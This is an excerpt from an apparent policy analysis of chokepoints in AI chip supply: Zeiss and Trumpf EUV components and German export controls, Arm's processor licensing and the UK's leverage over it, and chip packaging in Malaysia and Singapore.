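| ASML: first working EUV prototype to commercial chips | 2001–2019 | 18 years | Potkin |
| Zeiss: early EUV workshop to ASML's first volume-production machine | 1995–2018 | 23 years | ZEISS, ASML |
| China: start of its programme to working chips, official target | 2019–2028 | 9 years | Potkin |
| China: the same, according to people close to the project | 2019–2030 | 11 years | Potkin |
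| Zeiss: breaking ground at Oberkochen to using the first building | 2022–2026 | 4 years | Tom's Hardware |

Analysts at JP Morgan noted that producing a working chip with the Chinese DUV machines is only a first step, because a chipmaker also needs high yield, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers.

A coalition that had ASML but had lost Zeiss would start from a better position than China. ASML knows what the optics have to do, and it could offer Zeiss's engineers jobs elsewhere. But Zeiss needed four years to get a building into use, and a new producer would also have to make the measuring equipment and learn the polishing and coating. Another country would probably need five to ten years to produce its first good EUV optics, and several more to match today's output. Replacing Trumpf's laser would probably take less time, since China's researchers found it easier to generate the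 light than to focus it, but there is no comparable evidence for a laser of full commercial power.

The EUV machines already in use would also need new optics during that time. Tin from the plasma gradually dirties the collector, the optic closest to the plasma, so a fab needs replacement collectors or someone who can restore the old ones.

### Other ways to print fine patterns

If another method could replace EUV, the German parts would matter less. Electron-beam tools draw a pattern directly on the wafer without a mask, and a Chinese one announced in Hangzhou can reportedly draw lines 8 nanometres wide. These tools are useful for making masks and prototypes but are far too slow to make AI chips in large numbers. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains that the beam has to cross the wafer point by point, while an EUV machine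 exposes a whole pattern at once.

Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned stamp into a soft layer on the wafer, so it needs no EUV light or mirrors. *A Chip War Made in Germany?* (Germann, Rolf and colleagues, 2024) considered it the most commercially viable rival to EUV, and Canon planned to sell a version from 2025 that could print the finest features. By June 2026 its value was still in dispute, with doubts about volumes, yields and its use for anything other than optical chips (Liu, 2026, *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*). Two of the five companies that Germann and colleagues list as developing the method are SUSS MicroTec in Germany and EV Group in Austria, so a coalition that switched to nanoimprint might still depend on second-tier states.

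A different EUV light source, such as a particle accelerator, would remove the need for Trumpf's laser, but the machine would still need mirrors. Zeiss's mirrors are therefore harder to do without than Trumpf's laser.

### Germany's export controls

The European Union's dual-use regulation requires a licence to export listed goods from the EU, and each member state issues its own licences. The EU list covers EUV machines and parts specially designed for them. Zeiss would therefore need approval from the German licensing office to ship EUV mirrors to China, even if ASML released it from their exclusive arrangement. In July 2024 Germany added its own licence requirements for some goods that the EU list did not yet cover, including quantum computers and certain chipmaking technology.

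American officials have wanted tighter German export controls. Germann and colleagues report that the two governments have discussed controls since at least 2023, when news reports concerned chipmaking chemicals, but had reached no formal agreement by the time of writing. The Netherlands and Japan had already agreed to follow American restrictions. According to CSIS, the Trump administration has called for closing gaps in the controls on components, which include mirrors and lasers. Germany has since joined Pax Silica, but it opposes the MATCH Act, an American bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment with US ones.

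German officials can also slow exports without a new rule. In 2023 they began screening SUSS MicroTec's equipment shipments to China more strictly, and the company complained of long delays, although the legal basis had not fundamentally changed. Germann and colleagues suspect American pressure but cannot confirm it.

### How German chip suppliers have responded to American controls

Germann and colleagues, political economists at British universities, asked whether German firms follow American controls on China. In a survey of the chip supply chain by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, they found 11 German firms that make things Chinese companies largely cannot. The 11 include Zeiss but not Trumpf, which their article mentions as a supplier to ASML.

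They first checked whether German equipment makers depend unusually heavily on Chinese customers. Trade data for 2022 suggest that they do not:

| Exporter | Chipmaking equipment sold to China | Share of its exports of such equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $8.9 billion | 28.7% |
| Netherlands | $2.5 billion | 14.7% |
| Taiwan | $2.2 billion | 34.4% |
| South Korea | $1.6 billion | 51.3% |
| Germany | $0.9 billion | 25.8% |

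They then used company reports and commercial databases to study three firms in detail. All three depend on the United States for technology, plants or suppliers, and all three looked for ways to keep their Chinese business:

- **Merck**, which makes chemicals and gases for chipmaking, has 64 percent of its long-term assets in the United States and earned 13 percent of its revenue in China in 2023. It was investing in a new Chinese site and replacing American raw materials with others.
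- **Siemens** owns one of the four leading makers of chip design software. It kept two Chinese distributors that had resold other Siemens software to universities with military ties, and dropped them only after the United States blacklisted them in June 2023.
- **SUSS MicroTec** moved the production of some machines from California to Taiwan, expanded there, and looked for suppliers to replace its American ones. China reportedly accounts for a third of its sales.

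None of this broke the law, according to Germann and colleagues, but it worked against the purpose of the controls. South Korean firms, by contrast, had begun reducing their investments in China before anyone ordered them to.

Germann and colleagues explain the difference by pointing to the car industry. All three firms supply Infineon, Germany's largest chipmaker, which earns about half its revenue from cars and 32 percent of it in China. German carmakers have a lot to lose there, and Chinese law lets the authorities seize the assets of companies that support foreign sanctions. A chip supplier that voluntarily cut off Chinese customers could cause trouble for its German customers.

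This gives the firms a reason to hesitate, but they may have had others. SUSS MicroTec's Chinese sales would be enough to explain its behaviour. The three companies were chosen partly because they are publicly listed and have good data, and none of them makes parts for EUV light paths. Zeiss SMT sells most of its output to one Dutch customer, so it has much less to gain from China than SUSS MicroTec does. The findings probably apply better to Zeiss's mask and wafer inspection tools, which have a wider range of buyers.

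### The danger that Germany stops supplying ASML

A deliberate stop to German deliveries is very unlikely, because Zeiss SMT would lose nearly all its revenue.

EU law makes it even harder for the German government to block deliveries from Oberkochen to the Netherlands. Goods move freely between member states, and the dual-use regulation requires licences within the EU for only a short list of especially sensitive items. Germany would have to invoke an exception such as public security, and the European Commission or ASML could challenge that decision in court. A coalition that included the Netherlands but not Germany would therefore have some legal protection for its supply, which it would not have if the supplier were outside the EU.

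China has more leverage over German industry than any other outside power, but it has little reason to demand such a stop. Chinese customers provided 29 percent of ASML's sales in 2025. None of those sales were EUV machines, but they included DUV machines, which contain Zeiss lenses. China would more likely press Germany to loosen its export controls.

Delay is a more realistic worry than an embargo. If Germany objected to a coalition's rules, it could be slow to approve Zeiss's expansion or refuse to let foreign inspectors into its plants, and neither would do Germany much harm. A fire or cyberattack at Oberkochen or Wetzlar is also more likely than an embargo. Making Germany a member would not prevent either, but it might help the coalition organise a second site.

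### The danger that German technology reaches outsiders

Zeiss is also unlikely to sell new EUV optics to an outsider. It would need a German licence and would risk its business with ASML for a customer that has no finished machine to put the optics in. Trumpf has similar reasons to refuse.

Older Zeiss optics are already reaching China without Zeiss's help. They include the lenses in the home-grown DUV machine. Chinese fabs have also reportedly bought optical parts through secondary channels to upgrade ASML machines they already own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. International banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment, and an auction site in China was offering old ASML machines as recently as October 2025. Germany has little control over this trade because the machines left the country long ago.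 Governments of the countries where the used machines are located and the dealers operate could do more.

Engineers who know how to make EUV mirrors could also take that knowledge out of Germany. China's recruiters concentrated on Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML and offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). Potkin names no one from Zeiss among the recruits. But optics are the Shenzhen project's biggest gap, so Zeiss's engineers are an obvious next target. China will probably try to recruit them or steal their designs whether or not Germany belongs to a coalition. Even a successful attempt would save China only part of the development time, because a recruit cannot bring the polishing machines or the measuring chamber.

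German firms will most likely keep selling outsiders whatever the law allows. After Japan added electron-beam lithography to its export control list in 2023, the German firm Raith continued to sell this equipment to China. These tools cannot replace EUV in volume production, but they can help a country make masks and develop its own machines. To stop such sales, a coalition would need Germany to change its rules or would have to rely on American law to reach the companies directly.

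## Arm's processor designs and the United Kingdom

Arm, which has its headquarters in Cambridge, sends a customer a design once, and the customer can put it into millions of chips, whereas Zeiss has to ship new mirrors for every EUV machine. Arm charges a licence fee and usually a royalty on every chip. Its revenue in the year to March 2026 was $4.9 billion, according to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). If the British government stopped Arm's exports, it could not take back the designs customers already have, so its leverage depends on how soon they would need new ones.

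### What Arm sells

People use the name "Arm" for an instruction set, for core designs and, since March 2026, for a chip. An instruction set is the list of commands a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A program built for one instruction set does not run directly on a processor that uses another. A core design is a detailed plan for a circuit that carries out those commands, and two cores with the same instruction set can differ greatly in speed. A chip is the physical product. A modern server processor contains dozens of cores, plus circuits that connect them to each other and to memory.

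Arm offers two main kinds of licence. Under an implementation licence, the customer builds a chip around a core that Arm has designed. Arm also licenses larger blocks, called compute subsystems, in which it has already connected the cores. Under an architecture licence, the customer designs its own cores using Arm's instruction set. Arm warns investors that large customers may choose architecture licences, which earn it lower fees. Microsoft's Cobalt 200 processor uses an Arm compute subsystem, while Nvidia designed its own cores for Vera, its newest server processor.

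Arm's licences may be fixed-term or perpetual, according to the shareholder letter in its *Form 6-K* (2026). A company with a perpetual implementation licence can keep making chips with the core it has licensed, but has no right to the next one. A company with a perpetual architecture licence can keep designing faster cores, though it may not receive later additions to the instruction set.

Arm can also end a licence early, but a long court case shows that this may have little effect. Nuvia, a start-up with an architecture licence, became part of the American chip company Qualcomm in 2021. Arm ended Nuvia's licence in March 2022 because Nuvia had not obtained consent to transfer it. Arm then sued in the United States to make both companies destroy what Nuvia had developed. In December 2024 a jury found that Qualcomm's own licence covered certain technology and that Qualcomm had not breached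 Nuvia's licence. The judge ruled in September 2025 that Nuvia had not breached it either, and Arm has appealed. More than three years after ending the licence, Arm had still not obtained an order to destroy anything. However, Qualcomm could rely on its own licence, so other customers might do worse.

### Arm's place in AI computing

An AI server needs a general-purpose processor, or CPU, to start programs, prepare data, send work to the accelerators, and manage storage and networks. The accelerators do most of the arithmetic, on units that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others design without Arm. Arm lists accelerators as a risk to its business because work that moves to them no longer needs a CPU.

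The largest AI companies nevertheless use Arm-based CPUs:

- Nvidia puts Vera, and its predecessor Grace, beside its own GPUs.
- Google's Axion is the CPU for its latest TPUs, the accelerators it designs for itself.
- Amazon has agreed to supply Meta with tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for AI agents.
- Microsoft says Cobalt 200 servers are running in more than 25 data centres, according to Arm.

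In June 2026 Arm said its architecture had passed 50 percent of the hyperscale cloud market, meaning the few largest cloud companies, as Wang (2026) reported in *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud*. In its November results, Arm said its share of servers at the top hyperscalers had risen from 15 percent in 2024 to over 50 percent in 2025, and that it expected more than 60 percent by the end of 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026).

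These figures appear to count new equipment. The original forecast, by Arm's cloud chief Awad, in *Half of the Compute Shipped to Top Hyperscalers in 2025*, was explicitly about shipments. Arm's share of the servers actually in use is probably much lower. Suppose servers last five years, companies buy the same number each year, and Arm's share was 10 percent in 2022 and 2023. With Arm's own figures for the next three years, its share of servers in use at the end of 2026 would be

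(10 + 10 + 15 + 50 + 60) / 5 = 29 percent

Rapid growth in purchases would raise this figure. It is also unclear whether "compute" means chips, cores or whole servers. StatementDog's *Arm Holdings PLC (ARM) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of a 2025 earnings call, gives an earlier figure for 2024 of about 18 percent instead of 15, and attributes part of the jump to Nvidia. Nvidia's earlier Hopper systems used x86 CPUs, the kind that Intel and AMD make, while its Grace Blackwell systems use Arm. One customer's choice of CPU therefore changed the total considerably, and a similar choice could reverse the change.

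Arm also cites the market researcher IDC, which found that spending on Arm-based servers with accelerators had overtaken spending on x86 ones. That measure presumably includes the price of the accelerators, which cost far more than the CPUs.

### Arm's first chip of its own

In March 2026 Arm announced the AGI CPU, a finished server processor with up to 136 cores. TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process, and its design starts from the same V3 subsystem as Microsoft's Cobalt 200, according to ServerNews' *До 136 ядер, 96 линий PCIe 6.0 и 12 каналов DDR5-8800* (2026). Despite its name, it is a general-purpose processor, not an accelerator.

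Wang (2026), in *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028*, reported that Arm had delivered initial units of its AGI CPU to several customers by July 2026 and planned to begin shipments by the end of the year. In November, Arm said the first commercial deliveries would come between January and March 2027. Customers want more than $2 billion of the chips by March 2028.

A customer that buys this chip cannot have more copies made elsewhere without the design, so a stoppage would hurt it sooner than a licensee. But the chips come from Taiwan and need never enter Britain. Wang (2026) noted in *Arm faces capacity squeeze as CPU demand tops US$2 billion* that Arm now also has to compete for wafers and memory. The new business therefore gives Taiwan more leverage over Arm's customers than it gives the UK.

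### What would happen if Arm stopped supplying designs

If the UK barred Arm from sending anything more to its licensees but left their existing licences valid, servers already in use would keep running. Licensees and their foundries would still have the design files, so they could keep making current chips and finish new ones based on cores they had already received. They would immediately lose Arm's technical support, including patches and bug fixes, and later they would not receive Arm's next core.

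Microsoft's Cobalt 200 processor gives an idea of the delay. Arm introduced the subsystem it uses in February 2024. Microsoft announced the processor in November 2025 and opened a customer preview in June 2026, 28 months after Arm's launch. A company that had just received a new Arm design could therefore go more than two years before its data centres were affected. The timetable below is a rough estimate based on this case.

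| Time after the cut-off | Companies that use Arm's cores | Companies that design their own |
|---|---|---|
| First months | Production continues, without help from Arm | The same |
| Up to 2 years | They finish chips based on cores already delivered | They also start new cores |
| 2 to 3 years | They miss the first new generation | They lack only new additions to the instruction set |
| 5 years | They use old cores, design their own or have switched | Their cores may no longer run the newest Arm software |

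Missing a generation would slow AI work less than the drop in CPU speed suggests. Amazon's Graviton5 machines offer up to 25 percent more computing performance than those with Graviton4. If a fraction f of a job's time depends on the CPU, and an older CPU takes r times as long over that part, the job takes

(1 − f) + f × r

times as long as before. With r at 1.25, a training job that spends a tenth of its time waiting for the CPU would take 2.5 percent longer. An AI agent that spends half its time running ordinary software would take 12.5 percent longer. After two missed generations of the same size, the figures would be about 6 and 28 percent. The fractions are illustrations, but they suggest that agents would suffer more than training.

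### Could buyers switch to x86?

Intel and AMD, both American companies, sell most x86 processors, and their chips already work with leading accelerators. Nvidia sells some of its Blackwell GPUs in servers with x86 CPUs, and in September 2025 it announced that Intel would build x86 processors for Nvidia's AI systems. AMD makes both accelerators and the CPUs that go with them.

Moving software back to x86 would take work but little new technology. Programmers would have to recompile each program, test it and tune the parts written for Arm. The large cloud companies still run both Arm and x86 servers, and most of their software existed on x86 first. Arm tells investors that customers rarely change architecture before the next generation of a product, because they have to pay for training, new tools and converting software. Chips already in design would be the hardest to change.

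Switching from Arm to x86 CPUs would reduce efficiency somewhat. Arm repeats Nvidia's claim that Vera has up to 50 percent more CPU performance than comparable x86 systems and twice the energy efficiency. Even if that is right, CPUs use only part of an AI server's power. If they use a tenth of it, replacing them with CPUs that need twice as much energy would raise the server's total by a tenth.

Getting enough x86 chips might be harder. If Arm-based servers make up 60 percent of new purchases by the top hyperscalers, replacing them all would require x86 suppliers to sell those companies 2.5 times as many chips. AMD could use some of the TSMC wafers no longer needed for Arm-based chips, but it would still need time to increase production. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also no longer design CPUs around their own needs, since Intel and AMD generally sell x86 chips rather than license the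 designs.

Reliance on Arm is likely to grow. Counterpoint Research's *Arm-based CPUs to Capture 90% of AI ASIC Server CPU Market* (2026) forecasts that by 2029, 90% of the CPUs in servers built around custom accelerators, such as Google's, will be Arm-based, as cloud companies' own designs gradually displace x86. But a Counterpoint analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware says the move from x86 has happened "generation by generation, configuration by configuration", and companies could presumably switch back in the same way during the two years or so that existing Arm designs remained good enough.

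### Could buyers switch to RISC-V?

RISC-V is an open instruction set that began at the University of California, Berkeley. Anyone may use it without a licence. The association that maintains it moved to Switzerland in 2020 because some members worried about American trade restrictions. No government can withdraw the published standard, but users still need software and someone to design a fast core.

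RISC-V cores have been slower than Arm's best. The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs XiangShan, one of the most ambitious open RISC-V projects. The target for its third-generation core was Arm's Neoverse N2, a server core from 2021, and Arm has since released faster ones. RISC-V also has less server software than x86 or Arm, though Nvidia said in July 2025 that CUDA, its software for running work on its GPUs, would support RISC-V CPUs. An American cloud company could replace Arm more quickly with x86 than with RISC-V.

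China has more reason to adopt RISC-V because it could lose access to both Arm and x86. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Chinese ministries were preparing guidance to encourage its use nationwide, and Alibaba introduced a RISC-V server core that year. Arm's sales suggest that the switch is incomplete. Arm earned 21 percent of its revenue from China in one quarter of 2025, and in July 2026 it said that several new buyers of the AGI CPU were in China.

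China also has its own Arm-based processors. Huawei designs the cores of its Kunpeng CPUs and uses these CPUs alongside its Ascend accelerators. A British ban on new designs would not stop Huawei from making Kunpeng CPUs, though a lack of advanced fabrication might.

### Which governments have a hold on Arm

Arm is a British company controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank and listed on an American stock exchange. In April 2026 Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, took on a second, part-time job running a SoftBank subsidiary. Arm has engineers in several countries, and it says a substantial portion of its employees and assets are in the UK and the United States. Its engineers in Austin, Texas, have designed many of its fastest cores.

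| Government | Connection to Arm | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Headquarters and many engineers | Refuse export licences; block takeovers and some technology licences |
| United States | Engineers, American technology and the largest customers | Refuse export licences; put pressure on customers |
| Japan | SoftBank | Put pressure on the owner, which can choose Arm's directors |
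| China | Arm China, the local licensing company | Put pressure on a company that already holds Arm designs |
| Taiwan | TSMC makes the AGI CPU | Stop finished chips |

Arm's American stock listing mainly obliges it to publish information. Its use of American technology gives the United States more power over it, because the United States claims control over some foreign products that contain such technology. In May 2019, after the US government blacklisted Huawei, the BBC reported that Arm had told staff to stop dealing with Huawei because Arm's designs included American technology. That October, Arm said its current instruction set and the next one were of British origin and that it could keep supplying Huawei. Whether American controls apply may therefore differ from one Arm product to another, and it depends partly on how Arm's lawyers classify each design.

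Arm says it needs both American and British licences to deliver its fastest server cores, the Neoverse V series, to customers in China. The Financial Times reported in December 2022 that Arm had decided not to sell these cores to Alibaba because it expected both governments to refuse licences. Arm has since offered Chinese customers slower cores that fall below the export-control limits, and says the restrictions have not materially hurt its business.

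The AGI CPU's Chinese buyers are harder to reconcile with those rules, because the chip uses V3 technology. Arm may expect to obtain licences, or the rules may be looser for a finished chip, whose buyer cannot easily copy or change the core.

The failed sale of Arm to Nvidia shows that several governments can influence who owns Arm. Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from SoftBank in 2020 for about $40 billion. The UK ordered an in-depth inquiry into competition and national security in November 2021. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the deal the next month, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm's technology to weaken its rivals. The European Union and China were also reviewing the deal when the companies abandoned it in February 2022. The UK never had to make a final decision, so the case does not show whether it would have blocked the sale alone.

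### Arm China

Arm reaches most Chinese customers through Arm China, which has exclusive rights to license some of Arm's designs there. Arm China accounted for 17 percent of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2025, but neither Arm nor SoftBank controls it. A SoftBank-controlled company owns about 48 percent, and Chinese investors own the rest. SoftBank can appoint only a minority of the directors.

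A British export ban could stop new intellectual property files from reaching Arm China, but the UK would struggle to enforce limits on the Arm files already stored on the company's own computer systems. Arm China's contract requires it to protect those files and forbids it to develop processor cores, but Arm admits that it has little ability to check how well the files are protected. Arm has also had trouble getting accurate information and prompt payment from the company. When Arm China's board voted in 2020 to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, he refused to leave and kept control for nearly two years.

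### What the UK could withhold by its own decision

British export controls cover emailing a listed design as well as shipping a machine. The government can also add technologies to the list, as it did for some quantum and semiconductor technology in 2024. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 also lets ministers block some purchases of assets, including intellectual property. They first used it to block a deal in July 2022, when they stopped a licence that would have let a Chinese company use image-sensor technology from the University of Manchester.

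With these powers the UK could refuse to let Arm export its fastest cores from Britain to China, even if the United States changed its mind and approved the exports. It could also add slower cores to the list. That would put up to about a fifth of Arm's revenue at risk and encourage Chinese firms to move to RISC-V. It would have little effect on chips based on designs those firms already have.

Withholding designs from the United States would be much harder. British exporters can send most listed civilian technology to close partners under general licences, which ministers could withdraw. But if Arm's engineers in Texas design a core and deliver it to an American customer, nothing need be exported from Britain. Arm could move more work there, and SoftBank could move Arm's headquarters. The UK might try to use its ownership or investment laws to block such a move, but that would risk a long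 legal dispute with a company whose largest customers are American. The UK, a founding member of Pax Silica, has also shown little sign of wanting such a dispute.

An AI coalition could therefore leave the UK without a vote and still have working CPUs for several years, long enough for its members to move to x86. A coalition that wanted to deny China the best Arm cores could rely mostly on American controls, at least for cores with enough American technology in them. British cooperation would cover designs of purely British origin.

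The UK could also withhold records. Most licensees report to Arm how many chips they ship so that it can calculate royalties. In systems with a fixed number of accelerators per CPU, inspectors could use those reports to help check a manufacturer's figures, although the reports would not count accelerators directly.

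## Packaging and testing in Malaysia and Singapore

Foreign companies own most of the large chip plants in Malaysia and Singapore, whereas Zeiss is German and Arm is based in Britain. Intel opened its first overseas assembly plant in Penang, in northern Malaysia, in 1972, according to The Star's *Time for Malaysia to keep its edge in global chips* (2024). The host governments can close such plants, but the owners can open others elsewhere. How much either state could demand of an AI coalition depends largely on how long it would take to open those replacements.

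### Ordinary assembly and test

A finished wafer may carry hundreds of dies. An ordinary plant turns them into chips in six steps:

1. A tester touches fine needles to each die's contacts and records which dies work.
2. A grinder thins the wafer, and a saw or laser cuts it up.
3. A machine picks out the good dies and fixes each one to a metal frame or a small circuit board.
4. Another machine connects the die to the frame, usually with wires thinner than a hair. In the alternative, called flip-chip, the die sits face down on bumps of solder.
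5. A press moulds plastic around the die.
6. Testers run the finished chip at different speeds and temperatures and reject any that fail.

Several manufacturers sell machines for each step, and contractors in many countries operate them. The work takes skill because it must be done cheaply, millions of times, with very few faults. If a package fails, the plant usually loses one inexpensive die.

Before moving a chip to another plant, a customer has to approve that plant's work. One standard reliability test keeps samples hot and running for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and the whole approval process usually takes months. If the other plant has idle machines, approval takes up most of the time needed to replace the original plant.

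### Advanced packaging

A lithography scanner can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which limits the size of a single die. As Intel (2026) explains, advanced packaging gets round this limit by joining several dies so closely that they work almost as one. For an AI accelerator, the work goes roughly as follows:

1. A memory maker stacks memory dies and links them with vertical connections to form HBM. Micron's current HBM4 has 12 memory dies per stack, and customers are testing samples with 16, according to 권 (2026), in *마이크론, HBM4 증설 속 대만 신공장 차질…삼성·SK 추격 변수*.
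2. The packaging plant prepares the wiring between processor and memory. TSMC's CoWoS uses a broad layer, called an interposer, beneath all the dies. Intel's EMIB uses small silicon bridges, set into the substrate only where two dies meet.
3. Machines place the processor and the HBM stacks on this wiring and bond thousands of tiny contacts.
4. The plant fills the gaps with resin, attaches a lid and tests the whole package.

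The newest version of EMIB also carries power up through the bridges. In December 2026 Intel said it had begun making the first batches of a package about 120 millimetres square, 2.25 times the area of the earlier 80-millimetre size, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). A large substrate can bend as it heats and cools, which pulls the contacts out of line. It also uses up material faster, since a panel 500 millimetres square fits 36 of the smaller packages but only 16 of the larger.

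Faults multiply, as light losses do in an EUV machine. If each bridge and its connections work with probability y, a package with n bridges works with probability

y<sup>n</sup>

The smaller package has 12 bridges and the larger has 20, and Intel eventually wants one with more than 200, according to 권 (2026) in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*. The success rates below are illustrative.

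| Success rate per bridge | 12 bridges | 20 bridges | 200 bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 82% |

Each failure can waste a processor and several memory stacks. Intel says its substrate yield is ahead of its year-end target, but it has not published the share of finished packages that work.

Changing supplier is also harder in advanced packaging than in ordinary assembly. Designers have to rework and retest an accelerator laid out for TSMC's interposer before it can use Intel's bridges. That probably takes a year or more, even if the new plant has spare capacity. If it doesn't, the customer has to wait for someone to build and equip another.

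### How much of the world's assembly Malaysia and Singapore do

Malaysia has about 13 percent of the world's outsourced assembly and test capacity, more than half of Southeast Asia's share, according to go-international, an Austrian export programme. Industrial Info attributes the figure to Malaysia's investment authority. SpaceDaily repeated it in December 2025, but The Star had published the same figure in July 2024, so it is probably not a new measurement. It is also unclear what the figure covers. SpaceDaily describes it as a share of the whole market, but "outsourced" would exclude plants such as Intel's, which package their owner's chips.

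There is no comparable, widely used figure for Singapore's share. If Malaysia has more than half of Southeast Asia's total, the region's other countries together have less than 13 percent. The Philippines, Vietnam and Thailand account for part of that, so Singapore's share is probably well below 10 percent. China's share is about 30 percent.

If Malaysia stopped packaging and testing chips, plants elsewhere would have to raise their output by about 15 percent (13/87) to make up for it. They could do so fairly quickly in a slow year. In a boom, buyers would compete for the available capacity, and companies that sell AI servers could outbid makers of cheaper goods.

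### AI chips in Penang and Singapore

Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90 percent. Even if Malaysia had half of the remainder, its share would be only about 5 percent.

Intel's new complex in Penang is the main reason to expect growth. According to TrendForce (2026), the site will sort and prepare dies and will use EMIB and Foveros, Intel's method for stacking dies. Intel pledged $7 billion for it in 2021. Malaysia's prime minister called the factory 99 percent complete in December 2025, and the figure was still 99 percent a year later. The remainder is mostly equipment, on which Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion over two years from 2027. A new assembly plant in Penang, PG18, began initial operations in 2026 and is due to open formally in January 2027.

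Intel has shipped more than 150 million products that use Foveros or an older form of EMIB, but most were presumably its own PC and server processors. Its outside customers for AI chips are recent. Microsoft became the first to commit publicly to EMIB in November 2026, according to Shilov (2026), *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*. Intel also packages chips in New Mexico, and the contractor Amkor offers EMIB too, so Microsoft's order could be filled without using Penang.

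Singapore's new role is in packaging high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Micron broke ground there in January 2025 on a $7 billion HBM packaging plant, the country's first, and planned to start operations in 2026. The first machine arrived on 19 November 2026, and Micron now expects its first output in early 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *美光新加坡HBM先進封裝廠首部機台移入 2027年初首批產出* (2026).

Counterpoint Research put Micron's share of the HBM market at 18 percent in the second quarter of 2026, behind SK hynix at 50 percent and Samsung at 33. If Micron keeps that share and comes to package half of its HBM in Singapore, a stoppage there would remove 9 percent of world supply. If HBM is the scarcest part of an accelerator, as it often has been, accelerator output would fall by about as much until Micron or its rivals made up the shortfall. Micron has already sold 75 percent of its planned memory output for 2027,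 which suggests there would be little to spare.

Malaysia also has a growing role in substrates. The Austrian company AT&S plans to invest €1.5 to €2 billion in its plants in Kedah, the state next to Penang, according to Xinhua's *Malaysian PM lauds AT&S investment amid AI demand surge* (2026). The chip designer AMD and another large customer have made long-term commitments to the project. The new lines will make substrate cores, which must stay flat under large AI packages. Japanese firms remain the main alternative suppliers.

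### Singapore's assembly machines

Singapore's strongest position on paper is its 98 percent share of integrated assembly tools, machines that combine several assembly steps. Lin, the source of this older figure, does not name the makers. Two firms fit the description:

- **ASMPT** has its headquarters in Singapore and its stock listing in Hong Kong, according to ISES, a conference organiser. Its range covers nearly every step, from cutting wafers to final inspection, as listed in SEMI's *ASMPT Limited*, an industry directory entry.
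- **Kulicke & Soffa**, best known for machines that attach wires to chips, lists a Singapore address in SEMI's *Kulicke & Soffa Pte Ltd* but trades on the American Nasdaq exchange.

The 98 percent figure may well have been right for this narrow category, but it would be wrong for assembly equipment in general. MarketPublishers' *Global Semiconductor Packaging and Test Equipment Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) lists more than a dozen leading manufacturers, including several in Japan, three in South Korea and Besi in the Netherlands. The category is also a poor guide to AI chips, for which bonding machines matter most.

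To make HBM, a thermocompression bonder presses each die onto the stack and heats it until the solder between them melts. A hybrid bonder joins the copper contacts directly, without solder. This allows thinner stacks and denser connections but requires extremely clean, flat surfaces. Memory makers still rely mainly on thermocompression.

| Maker | Headquarters | Role in bonding for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
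| Hanmi | South Korea | Leading supplier of thermocompression bonders for HBM |
| SEMES | South Korea | Owned by Samsung, and supplies its HBM lines |
| Hanwha Semitech | South Korea | Newer supplier to SK hynix |
| Besi | Netherlands | Leader in hybrid bonding |
| ASMPT | Singapore | Sells both types |
| Kulicke & Soffa | Singapore | Sells thermocompression bonders, chiefly for processors |

A coalition that included South Korea and the Netherlands could therefore keep its own HBM lines supplied without Singapore. But a memory maker already using ASMPT's machines would need time to approve Hanmi's, and would want spare parts for the old ones in the meantime.

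Chinese memory companies are trying to make their own HBM. If South Korea and the Netherlands denied them bonders, ASMPT would be an obvious alternative supplier. Singapore has jurisdiction over ASMPT's headquarters, but the company also has factories in other countries, including China, so a Singaporean ban might not stop sales of everything it makes.

American companies also build chipmaking machines in Singapore. Applied Materials opened a $500 million campus there in June 2026 (Lim, 2026, *Applied Materials boosts Singapore manufacturing operations with US$500 million campus*). These machines count as American in statistics based on company headquarters, but Singaporean customs could still hold them at the port.

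### What the host controls and what the owner can move

The host government has four main levers over a foreign-owned plant:

- **Customs:** Officers can hold finished chips at the airport within hours. They can also stop the wafers and chemicals coming in.
- **Permits:** Officials can refuse approval for a new building or withdraw a plant's licence, though the owner may challenge this in court.
- **Labour:** The government can limit visas for foreign engineers, or send everyone home, as Malaysia did with many workers in its 2021 lockdown.
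- **Land and power:** A Singaporean state agency, JTC, leases out much of the country's industrial land. At Micron's groundbreaking, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, spoke of importing electricity and developing cleaner sources.

These powers let a host stop a plant but not run it for its own purposes. Micron makes its HBM dies in other countries, so a seized packaging plant in Singapore would soon run out of dies to stack. Intel's Penang complex likewise needs wafers from fabs abroad.

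The owner can redirect wafers in weeks if it has another plant that its customers have approved. Moving machines takes months, because engineers have to dismantle and recalibrate them, and the host's customs officers could refuse to let them leave. A new plant takes years:

| Plant | Cost | Start of work | First production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Penang | $7 billion pledged | Pledged in 2021 | 2026, initial operations |
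| Micron, Singapore | $7 billion | January 2025 | Early 2027 |
| Amkor, United States | About $7 billion | 2025 | 2028 |
| SK hynix, United States | Over $4 billion | Announced in 2024 | Second half of 2029 |
| Samsung, South Korea | About $0.9 billion | November 2026 | 2029 |

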